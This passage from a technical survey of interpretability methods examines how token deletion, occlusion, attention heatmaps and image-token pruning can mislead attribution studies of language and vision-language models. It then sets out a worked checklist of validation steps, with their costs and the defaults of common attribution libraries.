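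In a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method, and 2.31 on Soft-NS, compared with 0.50. These are the measures that Huang and Chan corrected, and Pramanik and colleagues don't report how many words each method kept. Some of the Soft-NS results are negative and others exceed 2, but the formula given earlier gives only values from 0 to 1. HETA's evaluation must therefore use a different scale, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table above.

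Pramanik and colleagues also built a test that doesn't depend on Soft-NC or Soft-NS. Each of its 2,000 prompts has a story passage, then a science passage containing the answer, then the question. The test subtracts the credit given to the story from the credit given to relevant words in the science passage. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and ReAGent came second with 3.35 to 3.78. The credit HETA assigns is never negative, and Pramanik and colleagues say it sums to one. If so, the difference can't exceed 1, so these results must also involve some further scaling.

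The fixed order is the more serious problem. The science passage always comes second, closer to the prediction, so any method that favours recent tokens has an advantage. Attention rollout, which tends to favour the first token, scored worst. Putting the science passage first in half the prompts would separate position from relevance. HETA may well be the better method, but its published gains can't establish that until someone repeats the experiments while controlling for word count and passage order.

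MACS has the soundest evaluation of the three. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for tokens that keep receiving strong attention throughout the network. In each layer, MACS finds the largest attention weight that any head gives to input token $i$, here called $m_{\ell i}$, and multiplies the results over all layers:

$$C_i=\prod_{\ell}\left(0.8\,m_{\ell i}+0.2\right)$$

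The 0.2 prevents one inattentive layer from wiping out a token's score. (The method also shares out the attention that goes to earlier answer tokens, but leaving out this step made almost no difference.)

In Llama-3.1-8B, MACS ranked the answer tokens better than AttnLRP (0.601 against 0.565, each ±0.03) on 350 questions with a passage containing the answer. Attention rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 of random scores. This measure involves no perturbation, but it tests whether a method finds the answer in the passage, not whether it shows which tokens the model used. Lan and colleagues also score each method by its best result across the steps of the generated answer. AtMan, a perturbation method that scored 0.315, produces only one map per answer, so it had only one result to count.

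The faithfulness test used the attention mask to hide up to 20% of the passage, and compared hiding the top-scoring tokens with hiding the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers avoided deletion because it would move the other tokens, and they ranked only passage tokens, which kept the special tokens at the start out of the test. MACS and AttnLRP scored about equally on one measure, at 0.315 and 0.323, while rollout scored 0.082. This design avoids both the position shift and the loss of the first token, but hiding tokens still redistributes attention. If the mask took effect only once the model began to write, later passage tokens could also still hold information from the hidden ones.

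### Image patches in a row

In most vision-language models, a separate encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each into a vector. An autoregressive language model receives these vectors as tokens, usually placed between the system instructions and the user's text.

If an image is split into three rows of three patches and read from left to right and top to bottom, patch 4 lies directly below patch 1 but comes three places after it in the sequence. Patch 3 comes just before patch 4 but lies on the opposite side of the image. In the language model, the causal mask lets patch 9 attend to all the other patches, while patch 1 can attend to none of them. Some newer models number image tokens by row and column, which corrects the distances but does not change the mask.

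The effect of occlusion therefore depends on where the researcher applies it. Covering part of the picture with a grey square, as Zeiler and Fergus did, leaves every token in place. But most encoders attend in both directions, so the square can change the tokens of patches it doesn't cover. If the researcher instead removes an image token after the encoder, the remaining image tokens may still contain information from its patch. With re-indexing, the removal also changes the positions of later tokens, and Chien and colleagues found that this could ruin a model's ability to locate objects.

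Patch order also matters for saliency. Changing patch 1 can alter the state of every other patch in the language model, while changing patch 9 can affect only the text. A gradient map of an object at the top of a picture therefore includes indirect effects that it can't include when the same object is at the bottom. No published study appears to have measured how much this changes the map.

### When the brightest patch is a sink

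The most common heatmap shows how much the text tokens attend to each patch, without using occlusion or gradients. People read it as showing where the model looked.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that some image patches in LLaVA-1.5 received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", although they showed neither. These patches had massive activations in the same two entries of the hidden state as the BOS token. Masking them hardly worsened the answers. They call the effect *visual attention sink*.

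In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about small objects whose locations were known. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the average attention per image patch. In seven models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which suggests that the language model largely determines whether sinks form.

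A patch is a sink because its key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 20 images. Removing that direction from the sink patches' keys cut their share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. When they gave the text sink's key to eight randomly chosen patches, those patches drew 91% to 97% of the image attention.

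Next they edited the keys of all the sinks, leaving queries and values alone, and compared the heatmaps and the answers.

| Model | Top patch lies on the object | Text attention on the text sink | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |
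| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | not reported | 85% |

In the first four models, the brightest patch in the raw heatmap was almost never the object in question, yet the models answered just as before when the sinks were removed. The freed attention went back to the text, and attention on the object didn't change. The object became the brightest patch in some images only because the sinks that had outranked it were gone. For these models, the interpretation that the brightest patch shows which part of the image the model used has "changed" on re-analysis. The edited heatmap is also unreliable, since its brightest patch still missed the object in 28% to 84% of images.

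The correction can't be automatic, because a sink may carry information the model uses. In Gemma-4, most layers attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the sink at the start of the text, and patches act as sinks instead. Unlike the other sinks, these patches have value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changes the output noticeably. Removing them from the heatmap would therefore hide part of what the model uses. The edit can also do harm where there is little to correct, as in Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks but whose accuracy fell from 68% to 61%.

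The choice of layer also affects what an attention heatmap shows. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in the early and final layers of the language model falls on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the question. A heatmap from the last layer, a common default, may therefore be one of the least informative.

### Is an unimportant image token safe to remove?

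Engineers remove image tokens to save computation, usually the ones that receive the least attention. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on when the tokens are removed and which others are removed with them. A model that still works after the removal therefore does not establish that those parts of the image didn't matter.

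If token $i$ has attention weight $a_i$ and value vector $v_i$, and $o$ is the attention output at the reading position, then removing the token changes that output by

$$\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,\lVert v_i-o\rVert$$

Removing a token with an attention weight of 0.2 changes the attention output by 0.25 if the token's value is at distance 1 from that output. Removing a token with a weight of only 0.05 changes the output by 0.53 if its value is at distance 10. Low attention alone therefore doesn't make a token safe to remove.

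To study the effect of removal depth, He and colleagues chose the 25% of image tokens that received the least attention in a deep layer of LLaVA and Qwen3.5. They removed the same tokens either before the language model or at one of several layers inside it, always keeping the original position indices. Waiting until layer 8 to remove them reduced the error in the final states by an average of 31.4% and the change in the answer's probabilities by 57.7%. Even tokens that received little attention in every layer of a range did more damage when removed early.

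He and colleagues describe this as a property of depth. A likely reason is that later tokens already hold copies of the image information, as they did with text. By layer 8, attention has had eight chances to copy information from an image token to later positions. Pruning the token at layer 8 may therefore have little effect because the model has already used the patch, so the experiment can't show that the model never needed it. Pruning can still save computation, since that only requires the answer to stay the same.

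Removing other tokens also changed which ones mattered. As the deleted share rose from 25% to 75%, He and colleagues recalculated which of the first 25% of tokens deleted would help most if restored. The overall order stayed similar, with correlations of 0.87 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen3.5, but 31% of the top candidates changed in LLaVA and 20% in Qwen3.5. Scores from one-at-a-time removal are therefore not enough to determine exactly which group of patches is expendable.

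### Findings that stand

The safest findings are supported by several perturbations with different weaknesses. One such finding is that, in short factual prompts, information about the subject has largely reached the last position by the upper layers. Geva and colleagues blocked the path from the subject to the last position in GPT models, Endy and colleagues did the same in Mamba, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the subject's state. All three sets of results fit the finding, and none of the experiments deleted a token. The narrower idea that feed-forward networks at the subject's last token store the fact has weaker support, because the main evidence for it weakens when researchers replace words instead of adding noise.

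The finding that the models Herasimchyk and colleagues tested are sensitive to the ends of a text also holds up, since gradients and blanked-out embeddings gave nearly the same profile. So does the finding that sinks form on image patches that full-attention models don't need. Kang and colleagues masked the patches and Zhang and colleagues changed only their keys, in different models, and neither change spoiled the answers. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the sink by letting the BOS token read the whole prompt, attention moved towards the prompt's content, but Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 77.3% to 78.6%. This also suggests that a heatmap can change far more than performance does.

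Plain attention rollout does badly by every standard used so far: gradients, blanked-out tokens, leave-one-out scores in BERT, and the location of answers in a passage. The weaknesses of the individual tests matter less here, because it is hard to think of one flaw that would bias all of them against rollout.

Most attribution methods carry some information about which words are enough to preserve a prediction. In Huang and Chan's tests, they beat random scores on the corrected Soft-NS, with both free and frozen attention, and when words were added back in order of importance. ReAGent barely beat random scores in the last test, with 0.212 against 0.213 on Llama, where lower is better. The best method depended on the test. On Llama, DeepLIFT did best when words were added back, and Value Zeroing did best when they were removed.

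## Which checks should a perturbation study report?

The ten checks below cover the main ways a perturbation score can mislead in an autoregressive model. They follow the order in which a researcher would run them, and an invented example shows how each one affects a study's conclusion.

The prompt is "My dog never chased your cat, so they are still", and the model's top next token is "friends". Each word is one token and a BOS token comes first, so "never" is at position 4. A researcher deletes "never", lets the software re-index the remaining tokens and finds that the log-probability of "friends" falls by 0.90. This multiplies its probability by $e^{-0.90}=0.41$. Deleting any other word before the comma doesn't cause as large a drop, so the researcher concludes that "never" is the most important of the six.

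### State the question

Before running the experiment, the researcher writes down the output, the score, the text that stays fixed and the tokens that can receive credit. The check passes if someone else could compute the same number from that description. If it fails, readers may misunderstand what the score measures.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions and found that 29% of the attribution went to answer tokens the model had already written and 25% to the question. The later checks should change only the eligible tokens and use the same score.

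The output in the example is a single next token, so there is no generated prefix to hold fixed. The claim covers only the log-probability of "friends", not any text the model would generate after it.

### Test the set-up on one prompt

Changing a token must leave every earlier state as it was. The researcher replaces "your" with "my", runs both prompts and compares the states at all earlier positions in every layer:

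$$\max_{\ell,\;i<j}\bigl\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}(x)-h_i^{(\ell)}(x')\bigr\rVert\le\tau$$

Here $j$ is the position of the changed token and $\tau$ is the rounding error, which the researcher can estimate by rerunning the original prompt in a different batch. A difference larger than $\tau$ points to a mistake in the mask, padding or position indices, or to a model that isn't fully causal.

No single value of $\tau$ suits every model. TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, part of the manual for a library that reads and changes models' internal states, gives the example of Mixtral, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks. A tiny rounding error can change which networks it selects. In 16-bit arithmetic, the differences between the library's output scores for Mixtral and the standard version's had a standard deviation of about 0.002. In the invented example, the largest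 difference is 0.00002, which is smaller than the 0.00003 difference between two runs of the same prompt, so the 0.90 remains valid.

The next check is whether each prompt starts with a BOS token, which the researcher can see by printing the prompt's tokens. Even similar models differ on this. In *Is there no BOS token?*, a Hugging Face user, viktoroo, showed that Llama 3's tokeniser adds the token by default while SmolLM2's doesn't, although SmolLM2 has a Llama-type architecture. If the developers trained the model with a BOS token, the token should stay in every run.

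The check passes if the original and altered prompts start with the same token. Running both prompts once without that token shows how much the score depends on it. In the example, the drop for "never" is 0.90 when both runs include the BOS token and 0.70 when neither does. The study keeps the token in both runs and reports this choice.

### Delete the word in two ways

For the next check, the researcher deletes a word and runs two versions of the input for every scored word, one with the positions re-indexed and one with the gap kept. *WeDLM* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, writes a model's input as pairs of a token and a position, $(x_t,p_t)$. In this notation, deleting "never" gives ("chased", 4) with re-indexing and ("chased", 5) with the gap kept.

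| Word | Deleted, re-indexed | Deleted, gap kept | Replaced with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| never | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| chased | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| your | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| cat | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The check passes if the two deletions give similar scores and rank the words in the same order. It fails here because keeping the gap lowers the score for "never" from 0.90 to 0.60, while "chased" drops only from 0.75 to 0.70 and now ranks first. A third of the original score for "never" therefore depends on the position numbers. The researcher can't tell whether the shift or the unfamiliar gap caused the difference, but "never" is no longer clearly the most important word.

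### Try another replacement

A second kind of replacement should have different weaknesses from the first. For the last column of the table, the researcher replaced each word with 20 random single-token words in turn and averaged the drops. This leaves no gap and moves no tokens, but it produces nonsense.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words, then

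$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Between gap-kept deletion and random words, four of the six words move by one place in the ranking, which gives $\rho=0.89$. There is no standard threshold for agreement, but a sensible point of comparison is the agreement between two separate sets of random words, since different kinds of replacement will rarely agree better than two sets of the same kind. Low agreement means the ranking depends on the replacement, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found for an instruction-tuned Gemma.

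The correlation can hide a change in the top-ranked words. The two deletion columns correlate at 0.94 but rank different words first, so it also helps to report the overlap among the highest-ranked tokens, as Nguyen does for the top five. Gap-kept deletion and random words both rank "chased" first and "never" second, so the study can now report that "never" probably ranks second.

Bau Lab also recommends checking whether several attribution methods agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods all remove tokens in the same way, because they may share an error. A study that ranks the methods must also remove the same amount of text for each, since Huang and Chan found that unequal amounts distort the comparison.

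### Measure how unusual the altered text is

For each altered prompt, the researcher computes the average negative log-likelihood per token and compares it with the averages for 200 ordinary prompts of similar length. An average works better than a total, which can fall just because the deletion left fewer tokens. The check passes if about 1% of the altered prompts exceed the 99th percentile of the ordinary prompts.

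A failure is only a warning. Replacing words that plainly don't matter, as suggested earlier, shows whether the strange text changes the model's predictions.

In the example, 14 of the 20 random replacements for "never" exceed the threshold. The other six lower the log-probability by 0.50 on average. The estimates for "never" now range from 0.50 to 0.60, apart from the original 0.90.

### Compare with other tokens at the same position

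The researcher deletes the token at position 4 from each of the 200 ordinary prompts, again keeping the gap, and records how far the log-probability of each prompt's own top next token falls. The average drop is 0.50, only 0.10 less than for "never". In 66 of the 200 prompts, the drop is at least 0.60. Counting "never" itself as one more case, the share is

$$\frac{1+66}{1+200}=0.33$$

A third of the tokens at that position matter at least as much as "never", so its effect is not unusual for that position. The word would stand out if this share were small, say below 0.05.

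The comparison has to use the same kind of deletion throughout. Subtracting 0.50 from the re-indexed score of 0.90 would give 0.40, which is four times the actual amount by which "never" exceeds the average.

Repeating this at every position of varied prompts gives a position profile. Bau Lab recommends also comparing the model with a randomly initialised copy, because any pattern that appears in both may come from the architecture.

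### Recompute the cache and align the prompts

If the software caches keys and values, the researcher has to clear them from the edit onward and rerun the remaining text. The check passes if the result matches a run with an empty cache, within rounding error. In the example, removing only the cache entry for "never" before processing the last token gives a drop of 0.15 instead of 0.60. This shortcut would have made "never" look almost irrelevant, the same kind of error that Zhou and colleagues measured in real models.

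Activation patching needs prompts that match token by token. The researcher replaces "never" with "often", which lowers the log-probability of "friends" by 1.20, then copies states from the original run into the altered one. Three of these patches have results that follow from the architecture:

| State copied from the original run | Drop recovered |
|---|---|
| Any state at "My" or "dog" | 0 |
| The state at "never", before the first layer | 1.20 |
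| The state at the last position, after the last layer | 1.20 |

The first patch copies a state that is the same in both runs. The second restores the only token that differs, and the third restores the state from which the model makes its prediction. Any other result, beyond rounding differences, means that the positions don't line up or the patching code has a bug.

The 1.20 doesn't conflict with the 0.60. One number compares "never" with "often" and the other compares "never" with no word at all.

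### Test a case with a known answer

A random code can show whether a removal method really removes information. Suppose a prompt states "The code is 47" once, continues with other text and ends with "The code is". The researcher runs it with each code from 00 to 99. Once the code is gone, the remaining input is the same for all 100, so the model has to divide its probability among them without knowing which is right. Its average log-probability for the correct code then can't exceed

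$$\frac1{100}\sum_{c=00}^{99}\log p(c\mid\text{code removed})\le-\log 100\approx-4.61$$

A higher average means that information about the code still reaches the answer, perhaps through the cache or a generated prefix. In the example, the average is −0.1 with the code in place and −4.9 after deletion and recomputation, so the removal was complete. Moving the sentence to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt would also show whether the method ranks the code first in all three positions.

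This test can't detect when unfamiliar input has made a score too high. To detect that, the researcher needs a model in which some connections are known to do nothing, such as the tiny compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues used.

Grammar provides more natural tests. In "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of real sentences with the words that determine the verb marked. However, a model may not use the word that grammar requires, so a method that gives the credit to "cabinet" may be describing a faulty model correctly. A study can largely avoid this problem by using only sentences where changing "keys" to "key" flips the model's verb and changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" doesn't.

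Integrated gradients have a built-in test, because their scores should add up to a known total. Nguyen found a large mismatch in OLMoE, a model built like Mixtral, because its choice of feed-forward networks changed along the path from the baseline to the input. Holding that choice fixed made the mismatch much smaller. A correct sum doesn't prove that individual scores are right, and Nguyen found that this test can disagree with tests that remove tokens.

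The study began with the claim that "never" was the most important word. It can now report that deleting "never" lowers the probability of "friends" by 45% when the position gap is kept and by 59% when later tokens are re-indexed, that "never" probably ranks second in importance, and that the 45% drop is ordinary for a word in its position.

### What do the checks cost, and what supports them?

Ordinary deletion takes seven runs for the example, one for the original prompt and one for each of the six words. The table shows the additional runs.

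| Check | Extra runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | 0 | published measurements |
| Earlier states unchanged | 2 | architecture |
| BOS token kept | 2 | published |
| Two kinds of deletion | 6 | published for image tokens and larger gaps; architecture for one word |
| A second replacement | 120 | published |
| Unusual input | 200 | published, though the measure is weak |
| Other tokens and position profile | 200 | published |
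| Cache recomputed | 1 | published |
| Prompts aligned | 4 | architecture |
| Known answer | 101 | the design of the test |

The total is 643 runs of a short prompt. Of these, 400 use ordinary prompts, but the study can reuse their results for every prompt of similar length. A profile for all six positions would need 1,000 more runs. The code test needs 100 runs with the code in place and only one without it, because deleting the code makes all 100 prompts identical.

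"Architecture" means that the check follows from how the model computes, so it doesn't need an experiment to establish it. But we can't infer from the architecture how large an error will be, and no published measurement gives the size for a one-position shift in a current RoPE model (see "What changes when a token is deleted from the prompt?"). The check on unusual input is based on measurements, but the evidence in "What can stand in for a token when the model has no mask symbol?" suggests that improbable text and unreliable answers don't always go together.

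### What do Inseq, Captum and TransformerLens do by default?

A researcher who accepts a library's defaults may fail some of these checks without noticing.

In Inseq, the default baseline for occlusion and integrated gradients is the unknown token. If the tokeniser has none, Inseq uses the padding token, or the end-of-sequence token if there is no padding token either. For GPT-2, this replaces "never" with an end-of-document token. When the user JanAthmer asked how to choose a different baseline, a maintainer replied that this required editing the source code. Inseq later added ReAGent, which the *v0.6.0* release notes recommend for avoiding out-of-distribution inputs.

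Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch models, offers two kinds of text input. The token-based kind replaces a token with token 0 by default, "which is commonly used for unknown token", according to Captum's *Utilities* page. Token 0 is the unknown token in Llama 2, but it is an exclamation mark in GPT-2 and Llama 3, so the default perturbation in those models is "My dog! chased your cat". The template-based kind replaces a word with an empty string, which amounts to deletion with re-indexing. TransformerLens lets the researcher choose the replacement.

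Inseq and Captum also treat the BOS token differently. Inseq replaces it like any other token, unless the model uses the same token to mark the end of a sequence. Captum replaces it unless the user lists it as a token to skip, as Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial does. When the user supplies the answer to score as text, Captum's published code tokenises it with special tokens included, so a Llama model can receive a second BOS token between the prompt and the answer. The user can prevent this by listing BOS as a token to skip or by supplying the answer as token IDs.

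TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one, to give attention heads a sink. But TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* page notes that its text-generation function ignores this setting and follows the tokeniser. A study can therefore generate an answer without the token and score it with the token. Adding the token by hand isn't always equivalent, because some tokenisers then split the text differently, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* page.

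None of the three keeps a gap by default. Inseq and Captum's token-based input both change tokens in place, so a single prompt keeps its positions. But Inseq pads batches on the left, so the result depends on whether the position indices skip the padding. In the Hugging Face software that runs most open models, the text-generation function skips the padding, but a direct call to the model may not.

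In the older TransformerLens interface, deleting a cache entry causes the index clash described earlier, because the positions of new tokens start from the number of entries in the cache, as the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows. Captum avoids stale states by building a new cache for each altered prompt.

Libraries also differ in what they explain by default. Captum scores the log-probability of a fixed answer, while Inseq explains one next token at a time. The library's version matters too. TransformerLens 3 loads a model's weights unchanged, but earlier versions adjusted them by default, so the same patching script can read different internal states.

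### The minimum for a small budget or an API

A researcher with little compute can limit the checks to the word on which the claim depends. Reporting the question, the token lists and the BOS token takes no extra compute. A basic audit then needs 48 runs: the original prompt, both kinds of deletion, five replacements of the same token length, and 20 other prompts with and without the token at the same position. With 20 comparisons, the smallest possible share is 1/21, or about 0.05, so this audit can identify only words that clearly stand out. A study that edits the cache also has to recompute it, and one that patches states has to align its prompts.

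Users of an API usually can't access position indices, attention masks or internal states. They therefore can't leave a gap in the position indices when they delete tokens, confirm that earlier states are unchanged or see which special tokens the provider adds. This makes replacement with the same number of tokens a better main test than deletion. Most APIs report a prompt's token count, so users can at least check that it hasn't changed.

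A study can use two kinds of substitute, 20 comparison prompts and the random-code test through an API. If the API doesn't return log-probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by generating many answers and counting how often each appears. In the code test, a model without access to the code should then guess it about once in 100 tries. Prompt caching doesn't distort the results if the provider reuses stored computation only for identical openings.

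The API user should also limit the claim to the change they tested. For example, API results can show that replacing "never" with "often" made "friends" less likely, but not that the word "never" contributed 0.90.
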